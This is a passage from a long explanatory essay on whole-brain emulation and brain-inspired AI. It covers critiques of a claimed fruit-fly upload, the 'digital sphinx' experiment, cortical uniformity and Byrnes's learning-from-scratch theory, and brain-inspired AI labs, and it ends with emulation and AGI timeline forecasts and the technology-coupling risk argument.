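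The most damaging technical objection is that the brain model doesn't coordinate the fly's steps. It sends something like "go forward" or "turn left", and the body's controllers turn that into leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the brain model could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation adds that the virtual world may be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment, which would make it impossible to tell whether the brain model is controlling its behavior.

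Eon compares its approach to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine. This is a reasonable way to simplify a car, but someone watching the car turn a corner learns very little about the driver, who in this comparison stands for the brain that Eon was said to have copied.

The fly's wiring probably did help choose between behaviours. In Shiu's shuffling test, a signal from sugar almost never reached MN9 unless the connection strengths were right, so Eon's fly would presumably not have fed properly with shuffled connection strengths. Choosing between behaviours is a smaller achievement than producing them, and a much smaller one than reproducing an animal.

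When The Verge put the criticism to Andregg, he stood by his claim but said that uploading isn't "a binary concept" and has different levels. However, as *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out, that would make Shiu's model a partial upload even before Eon worked on it, along with any other model that uses real wiring. Shiu conceded more, telling The Transmitter in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

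### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to Eon with an experiment that connected a simulated fly body to a network based on the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. She called the result a digital sphinx, and it was clearly not an upload. Her team had started the experiment in December, and she worked on the paper after Eon's video came out.

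The body sends sensory information to the worm network, whose 302 neurons stay fixed, as do the connections between them. An ordinary artificial neural network then converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this converter by deep reinforcement learning, which tries many adjustments and keeps those that raise a score. The score rose when the legs moved more like a real fly's, and after training the sphinx walked.

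If x(t) is the activity of the worm network at time t, the leg commands are

u(t) = D(x(t))

where D is the trained converter. Walking is a cycle, so D only has to attach the right leg command to whatever state the worm network is in at each point of the cycle. The states can be meaningless in themselves, provided that D can tell them apart. Engineers use the same trick in reservoir computing, where they leave a complicated network untouched and train only the part that reads it. Brunton's team argued that a randomly connected network would have done the job equally well, because all the learning happened in D.

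They didn't test this, though, and the eLife referees noticed. *The digital sphinx* appeared unrevised, with three public reviews. One referee thought the paper was well justified in challenging Eon but not rigorous enough itself, and wanted to see the worm's wiring replaced with a random network, a shuffled version of itself, or some other simple system. Another pointed out that a worm crawls by bending rhythmically, so its wiring may contain real rhythm-making circuits that training put to use for walking. If so, the result would be less absurd than it was meant to be.

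The third referee added that flies probably walk using simple rhythm generators too, and that a worm's wiring might do much worse at a task like navigating by sight. The sphinx is obviously wrong only because everyone knows it contains a worm's wiring, and the referee asked how Brunton's team would have known the model was useless if they had started with a fly's brain and connected the senses properly.

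The comparison with Eon isn't exact either, because Eon published no paper or code and Brunton's team had to choose their own task and training method. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts of its fly model. But Eon's own account describes body controllers that learned by imitation and settings staff chose by hand, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts the company's method with projects that rely on reinforcement learning. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that it was unclear whether Eon's fly was any more accurate than a random network.

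The experiment's main lesson doesn't depend on how Eon trained its fly. A body or converter that has learned to produce lifelike movement can do so with many different networks driving it, or with no copied brain at all. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. It looks more realistic than Eon's fly.

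A convincing test would therefore compare activity inside the model with activity in the real brain. For example, a ring of neurons in a fly's brain acts as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful copy should have the same moving patch, in the same neurons, without anyone training it to. The Carboncopies Foundation wants this comparison made across the whole brain, including when the fly isn't performing a task.

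The new maps that include the nerve cord may make such tests easier, because modellers can now follow the wiring from the brain to the neurons that move the legs. In September, members of the public used the male fly's map less rigorously. Mineault describes their videos of fly brains playing the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. The creator of the Beat Saber fly admitted that it had overtrained on one track, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play other tracks. In several of these projects, people had trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, so the wiring was irrelevant. Mineault enjoyed the projects but considers a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact fly connectome an unsolved research problem.

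### Mice and a cubic millimetre of cortex

The next large step is the mouse, whose brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. The biggest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre. The MICrONS project mapped a piece of this size from a mouse's visual cortex. That piece contains about 120,000 neurons, less than 0.2% of those in a mouse's brain.

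A piece like this is valuable for studying how the cortex processes sight, but modellers can't simply run it as a simulation, because many of its inputs come from outside the block and the microscope images show only their cut ends. Some of its neurons also send output to places the map doesn't cover.

Modellers of rodent brains therefore have to assume much of the wiring. In 2020 a team modelled about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex, estimating the connections from various experiments and then adjusting them until the firing resembled recordings from living mice. Because the team tuned the model to produce this resemblance, it is weaker evidence that the model is right. The fly models of Shiu and Lappalainen were not tuned to match recordings, so a match with real neurons was stronger evidence for them. According to Schons, nobody has yet built a rodent model in which a simulated brain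 controls a simulated body.

Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years looks very ambitious next to this. The company started its fly emulation with a finished brain map, a published brain model and a body that could already walk, and it has none of these for a mouse.

### Brain-sized networks

Efforts to simulate much larger brains are older than the fly maps. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013, the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. Blue Brain published models of parts of a rat's brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the roughly 200 million in a whole rat brain.

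Schons writes that this work produced useful tools and data, although several of the original goals were harder to reach than expected. One of the referees of the digital sphinx calls Blue Brain a failure, and uses it to warn that adding detail to a model doesn't guarantee a deeper understanding of the brain. These views are closer than they sound, because a project can produce good data and still not deliver the brain that people expected from it. Blue Brain also started almost two decades before even the fly's wiring was mapped.

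Computer simulations have since matched the number of neurons in a human brain. The human-scale simulation of 2024 had all 86 billion, though it ran far slower than a real brain. A team at the Jülich research centre in Germany has a network of 20 billion neurons, nearly a quarter of the human total, on the JUPITER supercomputer.

Neither network can be a copy of a real person's brain, because nobody has a wiring map of one. At most, the builders can give each region about the right number of neurons and each neuron about the right number of connections, then fill in the rest with statistics. Shiu's shuffled fly brain shows how much this can leave out. It had exactly the right number of neurons and mix of connection strengths, but in 99 runs out of 100 it failed at one of the simplest things a fly does, passing a signal from sugar to the mouth.

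Size matters for some purposes. Engineers can use a network of 20 billion neurons to test whether the chips exchange spikes quickly enough, and neuroscientists can use it to study activity that arises only in large populations. But whether a network can hold a memory or understand a sentence depends on which neurons connect and how strongly, which a neuron count doesn't measure.

Stanford's Digital Brain Project predicts human brain activity from brain imaging, without trying to copy the wiring. Such a model could be very useful in medicine, where a doctor may want to know how a patient's brain will respond to something but not care how the program got the answer. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, however, it is a simulation. It could predict a scan accurately without representing any particular neuron or synapse, and therefore without containing the person's memories.

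### Data as the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more than a shortage of computing power does. Schons estimates that a digital neuron and its synapses take up between 1 and 100 kilobytes, so a fly's brain would need at most about 14 gigabytes, and an ordinary laptop can run it. But he also estimates that each neuron usually needs thousands of parameters, which comes to hundreds of millions for the whole brain, and researchers have measured very few of these directly. Shiu dealt with this by using the same value of W for every synapse.

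Filling in the rest is slow. A researcher learns how one type of neuron responds to its inputs by guiding a glass electrode into a single living cell, and a fly's brain has thousands of types. Researchers learn what normal activity looks like by holding a fly under a microscope and recording its neurons while it walks or grooms. Schons thinks reliable recordings of a small insect's whole brain may come soon if current trends continue, but that recordings of a mouse's whole brain may not come until late this century, if ever.

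More data may not be enough unless researchers also know what to measure. The referee who criticised Blue Brain considers this unsolved, because biologists generally don't know which quantities matter or how finely to record them. The Usnea neurons in Shiu's study are a small example. The map showed their wiring but not that they probably depend on neuropeptides. The team learned this only because the model got the neurons wrong and someone then tested living flies.

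## Building AI from the brain's learning methods without copying a brain

A team that only wants a machine to learn the way a brain does can skip much of this measuring, because it needs just the brain's learning rules, written as code. This approach looks most feasible if the brain has few such rules. The cortex handles sight, hearing, movement, language and planning, and some researchers think it uses roughly the same learning algorithm for all of them, applied to different inputs. If this idea, called cortical uniformity, is right, a scientist who worked out how one patch of cortex learns would understand most of how the rest learns. Otherwise, each region might need decades of separate research.

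### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, has built a theory of the whole brain around a similar idea. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of its volume and consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

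Byrnes says a brain region "learns from scratch" if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would. He compares such a region to a blank flash drive, which is useless until someone writes data to it. Genes still supply the rules for changing connections and for deciding which signals to send, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns, but on this theory they supply no knowledge.

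The Steering Subsystem works from birth. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands above it, because the shape is often a diving bird. The mouse's genes can't connect this escape response to the neurons in its visual cortex that recognise such shapes, because what the mouse sees during its life determines which neurons those are. So the brainstem has its own, cruder visual system, with a bird detector wired directly to an escape circuit.

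This part of the brain also changes with experience, but in small, fixed ways. A rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt develops a larger appetite for it, and adjusting a single number could account for that change. So plasticity in a part of the brain doesn't show that the part runs a general learning algorithm.

The Steering Subsystem sends rewards and corrections to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simple example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms learn very different skills. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a related account by a researcher who proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specific targets into the brain, each training a different part of the cortex.

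Builders of brain-like AI would need at least some of the steering. Byrnes expects a machine to need something like curiosity early in its training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and speech, or it might spend all its time finding patterns in clouds. He thinks these drives may be fairly easy to program. Human social instincts look much harder, but he doesn't think intelligence requires them, so a team could build an intelligent machine without them.

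One way to test the division is to look at newborns. If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, anything useful that a newborn does without learning it must come from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

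Other evidence from babies is hard to interpret. Newborns stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so when they do it in response to an adult doing the same, they may not be imitating, as many scientists believed. Even when a behaviour is real, the baby may have learned it rather than been born with it. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning may begin in the womb. Brains also grow and learn at the same time, so there may be no clear point when the cortex is fully formed but hasn't learned anything. Byrnes says he isn't sure whether his view is mainstream among neuroscientists.

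### Evidence for a uniform cortex

The best-known evidence that one part of the cortex can do another's job comes from ferrets. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to a part of the brain that normally handles sound. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use these neurons to see.

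Some blind people provide similar evidence: they find their way by listening to echoes, and their visual regions learn to process the sounds. In a discussion of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author calls these findings decisive against the idea that each region of cortex relies on complex inborn circuitry for its own task.

The same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and often in other species too. A commenter raised this as an objection, but a uniform cortex could also produce this pattern. The nerves from the eyes reach the same place in every healthy brain, so a general learning algorithm would learn to see there each time. The ferret results are a better reason for caution, because the map of line angles in the animals' auditory cortex was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex. This tissue could learn to see, but perhaps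 not as well as visual cortex does.

Byrnes also thinks, based on anatomy, that parts of the cortex with different numbers of cell layers run the same algorithm with different settings. Some parts have three layers and others have six or more, but the tissue changes gradually between them. A neural network can lose units gradually and keep working throughout. If a programmer tried to turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles, a little at a time, most of the versions in between would do nothing useful. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because tissue that changes gradually under a microscope could still change abruptly in what it computes.

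He also compares the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, across species. It makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. A larger learning part seems to go with more flexible behaviour, but some parrots reach 77%, almost the same as chimpanzees. These proportions can't explain much of the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

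Hardly anyone thinks the cortex is exactly the same throughout. Byrnes accepts that its areas differ in thickness, cell shape and wiring, and claims only that a researcher who thoroughly understood one area would be well on the way to understanding the others. Learning from scratch requires even less uniformity. He says a cortex with 50,000 very different learning algorithms would still qualify, as long as all of them started without knowledge. But such a cortex would be a terrible target for an AI company to reverse-engineer. The shortcut of copying the brain's learning methods depends on uniformity, and the evidence for uniformity is strong enough to make the shortcut plausible but not strong enough to rely on.

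### Why learning rules might need less data

The human genome gives a rough upper limit on how much information the brain starts with. It has about 3.1 billion letters, and each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.78 × 10^9 bytes

The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, and it has to specify the rest of the body too. Storing the synapses of an emulated human brain would take more than 5 petabytes, about seven million times as much. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes makes a similar argument from the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in humans. He concludes that the brain's design can have at most a few thousand separate working parts for scientists to explain.

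Even a small learning algorithm could be hard to find. The genome works only inside a living cell, which turns its instructions into tissue over months of growth, and nobody can read a learning algorithm off the sequence. The calculation limits how much there is to discover, but it can't be used to estimate how long that will take.

Uniformity would also reduce the amount of tissue scientists have to study. Emulating a person requires that person's whole brain, but a learning rule shared by the entire cortex should be present in any small piece of it, including the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that researchers have already mapped. Scientists could repeat experiments on many animals without scanning a human.

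The finished program would also be easier to check than an emulation, because it only has to learn, not match a particular brain. Its builders could give it a task, see whether it improves, and replace any part they don't understand with a method that AI engineers already use.

The team would still have to find the brain's learning rules, which wiring maps don't show. A brain-like AI could probably work with a rougher version of these rules than a copy of a person would need.

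### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

Even with excellent data, somebody has to work out what the algorithm is. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how well the standard methods of neuroscience do this by applying them to a computer chip. Engineers already know exactly how the chip works, so they can tell whether the conclusions are right.

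The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran early Apple computers. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of it with 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviour", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. They could record every transistor at every moment, which neuroscientists cannot do with a mouse's neurons.

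First they disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study which abilities an animal loses when part of its brain is damaged. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. Each transistor does a very basic job, such as helping to add two numbers, and the games are in the software. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might miss this and conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was specific to that game.

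The researchers then compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as neuroscientists compare a neuron's firing with what an animal sees. Some transistors appeared to be tuned to a certain brightness, although none of them is designed to detect it. Averaging the activity across regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in recordings of brains. Another method, which looks for a few patterns that summarise all the activity, did identify the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real parts of how the chip works, but someone who didn't already know the design would have struggled to recognise them.

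Jonas and Kording concluded that many neuroscience methods, when used naively, don't produce a meaningful understanding. They argued against a popular belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data and that enough data, analyzed cleverly, will explain how the brain processes information.

Their chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. It runs whatever software it receives, so it was unlikely to have transistors dedicated to a particular game. Some parts of the brain do have specific jobs, and doctors have learned a lot about speech from patients with damage to particular regions.

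An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, shows how little such a discovery may explain. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers hit with hammers and finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She is right that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

Engineers understand a chip by grouping transistors into simple circuits, and these into larger units such as an arithmetic unit. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain can be broken down in the same way. Cortical uniformity is partly a guess that the brain can be broken down this way, with a small patch of cortex as the repeating unit.

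Jonas and Kording also couldn't test whether these methods would find a learning rule, because the 6502 doesn't change with experience. Byrnes thinks builders need only that rule. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he calls understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI "dramatically easier" than understanding it completely, and loosely compares it to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Engineers train such networks without being able to explain what most of the resulting connections do.

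On balance, the result is discouraging for anyone who plans to collect a huge amount of brain data and let software find the algorithm. It is less so for a team that starts with a theory of what the cortex does and uses data to test it.

### Whether emulation can do without understanding

The simulated chip itself supports the opposite approach, which is to copy a system without first understanding it. Enthusiasts photographed a real 6502, traced its wiring and simulated each transistor as a switch. The copy ran *Donkey Kong*, while the methods for understanding the chip failed. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to copy a brain in much the same way.

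Byrnes thinks it is impractical to copy a brain without understanding it, because neurons are much more complicated than switches. One of his eight examples is the cells that release oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow when a baby suckles. These cells fire together in bursts every few minutes. This behaviour is simple to describe, the cells are unusually easy to study, and researchers knew from the start what they were trying to reproduce. It still took them decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual cells. Part of the explanation for the bursts was that the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

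Another example is the disgust that people and animals develop for a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. A new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons after 15 to 30 minutes. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A scientist who measured only how those neurons respond to the previous few seconds of activity would miss both processes and might find the data impossible to explain.

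Byrnes suspects that a list of the brain's low-level parts would be about as long as a list of its high-level functions, even though a few kinds of neuron can make up many kinds of circuit. The thalamus, for instance, has junctions where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of the three sends signals from its dendrites. If there are as many odd components as functions, skipping the functions saves no work. Skipping them also leaves the team without a way to tell which details matter when the model fails.

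Robin Hanson argues the other side in *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes. He reasons that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the variables that carry them should be fairly well isolated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Engineers have already built working artificial ears without copying everything in a real one. The fly model built by Shiu and colleagues also partly supports Hanson, because it predicted feeding well with very simple neurons. But it failed on the Usnea neurons, probably because it lacked some of their chemistry, and Byrnes expects that sort of failure.

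Byrnes's examples suggest that emulating a brain without understanding it would be slow, though they don't prove it impossible. Each odd cell could take years of work, and nobody knows how many of them matter. If he is right, scientists will understand how the brain learns before they can copy anyone's brain, and a brain-like AI could come first.

### Flourish, Astera and Numenta

Flourish plans to equip its own laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that run through the layers of the cortex. If the cortex repeats much the same column throughout, a column is a sensible place to look for its algorithm. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier led the creation of Internet Explorer at Microsoft, founded the company with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. In June 2026 Wired reported that Jeff Bezos had supplied about a fifth of its $500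 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE.

Flourish wants an AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts, according to i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI the 500M bet on brain inspired intelligence*. The article says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the card would draw about 600, and reaching the target would cut that by a factor of 12 to 30. This compares only power, and a graphics card and a brain don't do the same amount or kind of work. Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years, and before then it wants to put a model that keeps learning onto consumer devices.

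All of these are plans. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, published before the funding round closed, reported that Flourish had not demonstrated a working model, a benchmark result or a product. It also said the company is designing algorithms for existing and future chips rather than making its own.

Astera, a non-profit institute in California, has committed even more money. In December 2025 it promised more than $600 million over ten years to study how the brain produces intelligence and conscious experience (Astera, 2025, *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*). Two months later its co-founder Jed McCaleb announced over $1 billion over the next decade for brain-inspired AGI (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). The announcements don't make clear whether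 the larger sum includes the smaller. Byrnes works for Astera, so he is not a disinterested judge of the field's prospects, although he worries about it succeeding more than most of its supporters do.

Tsao's programme is a more demanding test of understanding than most of those Jonas and Kording tried on their chip. Her team plans to record large numbers of neurons, work out a code for what the animal perceives, and write new patterns into the brain to see whether the animal's perception changes as the code predicts. Her main idea, which Astera calls a hypothesis, is that the brain combines basic units according to something like a grammar.

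The published results from the leaders of both programmes come from earlier work. In 2017 Tsao and Le Chang used the activity of about 200 neurons to reconstruct the faces that monkeys were looking at. This was an impressive reading of one small part of the brain's code, but it didn't show how the neurons had learned that code. At the company Vicarious, Dileep George built a brain-inspired vision system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. McCaleb says it needed about as few examples as a person would. Neither result is close to general intelligence, and Astera's two announcements describe the new teams' plans.

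George had also worked at Numenta, a company that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, co-founded in 2005. Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory makes the column even more important. He thinks each column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it senses it. Someone who touches a cup with one finger has to move the finger around to be sure what the object is. With five fingers on the cup, several columns can quickly settle on an answer by comparing their guesses, which Hawkins called voting.

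The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and is now a separate non-profit, has turned the theory into a program called Monty and made its code public. In 2025 its researchers reported that Monty could recognise simulated household objects and identify their orientation by moving a sensor over them. They also reported that it could learn new objects without forgetting old ones, and needed much less computation to do so than the conventional networks they compared it with.

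Monty directly tests a theory about the cortex. Neither Flourish nor Astera has yet published such a test. But ordinary AI could recognise a cup years ago, and the researchers say Monty is at an early stage. Monty might show that Hawkins has found a useful way to design software without showing that the cortex works that way.

### What AI has already taken from the brain

Convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising images, are a clear case of neuroscience helping AI. In the late 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to a line at a certain angle in one small part of the cat's view, and others responded to the same line anywhere in a larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima described an early convolutional network, with alternating layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell.

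A convolutional network checks every part of an image for the same small pattern. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 pixels in all. A layer with one detector per pixel, each connected to the whole image, would need 40,000 × 40,000 connection strengths, or 1.6 billion. If all the detectors share one five-by-five-pixel pattern, the layer needs only 25. The idea of small local detectors came from the brain, but engineers added the sharing as a shortcut. Neurons in different places have separate synapses and can't simply copy each other's strengths.

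Later researchers, including Yann LeCun, trained such networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Backpropagation is still the standard way to train AI systems, including large language models, but most neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this in the same way.

With reinforcement learning, the ideas went in both directions. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who had drawn on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, developed a method in which a program learns from the difference between the reward it expected and what it got. The difference is

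δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the total reward the program expects from a given situation, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the program raises its estimate for the situation it was just in.

Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern in monkeys' brains. When a monkey got juice it hadn't expected, neurons that release the chemical dopamine fired strongly. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped when it was due. With the reward and γ both set to 1, the formula gives 1 for the surprising juice, 0 for the expected juice and −1 for the missing juice. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published this explanation in 1997,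 more than a decade after computer scientists had begun developing the method.

Researchers disagree about how much credit neuroscience deserves for today's systems. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind with a doctorate in neuroscience, and three colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscience had supplied many of AI's main ideas and could supply more. Sutton drew a different conclusion from AI's history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that methods that make the most of growing computing power keep beating those that build in people's ideas about how minds work.

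Both can cite large language models as evidence. These models are made of artificial neurons, an idea that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts took from biology in 1943, and companies often refine them with reinforcement learning. But in 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all such models, to translate text, and much of the progress since has come from larger models, more data and faster chips. McCaleb, who is spending heavily to connect the two fields, says they now work "largely in parallel with limited integration".

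The brain seems to have inspired some of AI's starting points but contributed rather little to its recent progress. Sutton recommends general learning algorithms that improve with more computing power, and the cortex may run one, so his argument is weaker against cortical uniformity than it first appears. But no learning rule taken from the cortex has yet replaced backpropagation in the most capable AI systems.

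## Whether brain research could bring dangerous AI sooner

Brain research could add to the danger even if some other kind of AGI arrives decades before anyone copies a human brain. A copied brain couldn't then be the first dangerous AI, but the research could give other AI developers something useful long before the copy is finished.

### Which is likely to come first

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, within three to eight years. If they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says that either project could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50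 years longer.

The small animals would be much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that a project of that size would cost the low hundreds of millions of dollars and predicts results within the decade. But a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's and 30 million times the volume, so success with a fly wouldn't mean emulating a human brain was close.

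Schons's human emulation would also be generic, built from many people's data. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* broadly accepts his dates but takes his target to be a model with frozen synapses. That seems a little unfair, because Schons lists changes in wiring among an emulation's requirements. Either way, a copy of a particular person would come later. Sandberg's median date for the technology is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*.

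Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives one of the earlier forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the length of task AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In spring 2026 METR put this length at 16 hours or more for the best model it had tested. Starting from 16 hours, seven doublings would bring it to 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. That would take 28 to 32 months, until the second half of 2028. This extrapolation is fragile because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a program that completes year-long software tasks in half of its attempts may still fall short of AGI.

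The slow forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047. The study used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

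| Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI does year-long tasks half the time | Second half of 2028, if the trend holds | Extrapolated from AI Futures' doubling time |
| Emulation of a fly or young fish | About 2029–2034 | Asimov Press |
| Emulation of a mouse | 2030s, or ten years later | Asimov Press |
| AGI, on a demanding definition | 2047–2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
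| Emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Asimov Press |
| Technology for human emulation | 2064 (median) | Sandberg |

If the fast forecast is right, AGI will arrive before anyone has emulated a mouse brain. The slow forecast makes the timing closer than most people who write about this assume, because the panel's dates for AGI almost coincide with Schons's dates for emulating a human brain. But AGI probably comes first even if the panel is right, since Schons's dates are the optimistic end of a range that runs to the 2090s, while the panel's are a median. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and so sees essentially no overlap between the two timelines.

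AI could speed up the emulation work itself, so the two sets of dates may not be independent. Schons doubts that the gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work is handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows, and a new discovery could easily add to what has to be measured. Money might matter more. The memo's author thinks hundreds of billions of dollars, the sort of sum now going into AI, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doesn't expect anyone to spend it before AGI.

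### After AGI

The memo's author expects that if AGI arrived tomorrow and its owners immediately set it to copying a brain, the work would take around a year. That is the estimate even assuming free neuron tracing, excellent experimental design and about $10 billion of equipment.

Working out how neurons change with experience would take 3 to 12 months, mostly because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before they can be used in experiments. The 3-month estimate allows for two batches of neurons, one to derive the rules and one to check them. It also depends on molecular simulations being able to replace most of the other experiments. The team would then scan and emulate at least one mouse and compare the emulation's behaviour with the mouse's, which would take another 2 to 4 months. The human scan would take 2 to 4 months more.

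The three steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author's best case is about six months, presumably because some steps overlap, but the author thinks more than twelve is realistic. A careful team might want to copy a monkey first, and faults in long-term behaviour take time to appear however clever the AI is.

Although a year is short for a neuroscience project, it is a long time at the recent pace of AI progress. At AI Futures' rate, the length of task that AI can manage would double about three times while the team waited for neurons to grow and samples to stain. Any dangers from AGI would have had that year to appear before the first emulation ran.

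A copied brain is therefore unlikely to be the first dangerous AI. The memo's author goes further and concludes that emulation research hardly affects when AGI arrives. That is much harder to establish, because a project can affect other people's work even if it is never finished.

### Technology coupling

Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser described the worry about unfinished projects in their report on a workshop at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Some people wanted to speed up brain emulation in the hope that a copied human would be safer than a machine designed from scratch. But the research might first produce neuromorphic (brain-like) AI, which would have no human motives to make it safe.

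In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called this kind of link "technology coupling". Two technologies are coupled if developing one reliably leads to the other, either because the second is a necessary step toward the first or an obvious application of it. Bostrom thought emulation might need no great theoretical insight. But the work would produce a lot of anatomical data and improve models of the cortex, so he thought it had a good chance of enabling neuromorphic AI before producing an emulation.

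He left the policy question open. He thought the people with the best case for promoting emulation were those who despaired of controlling ordinary AI, weren't very worried about neuromorphic AI, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway. Their case has weakened since 2014, because the last condition now holds only if the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are roughly right and Schons's optimistic date is also right.

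### The case against emulation research

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher, developed this worry into a full argument in 2026, in the essay that introduced partial brain emulations. He wants a complete emulation to exist because he thinks an emulated person could improve their own intelligence and perhaps stop AGI from killing everyone, which he considers worth the considerable risk. But he argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems in building one would be quite bad, and that a typical project will end up in that range.

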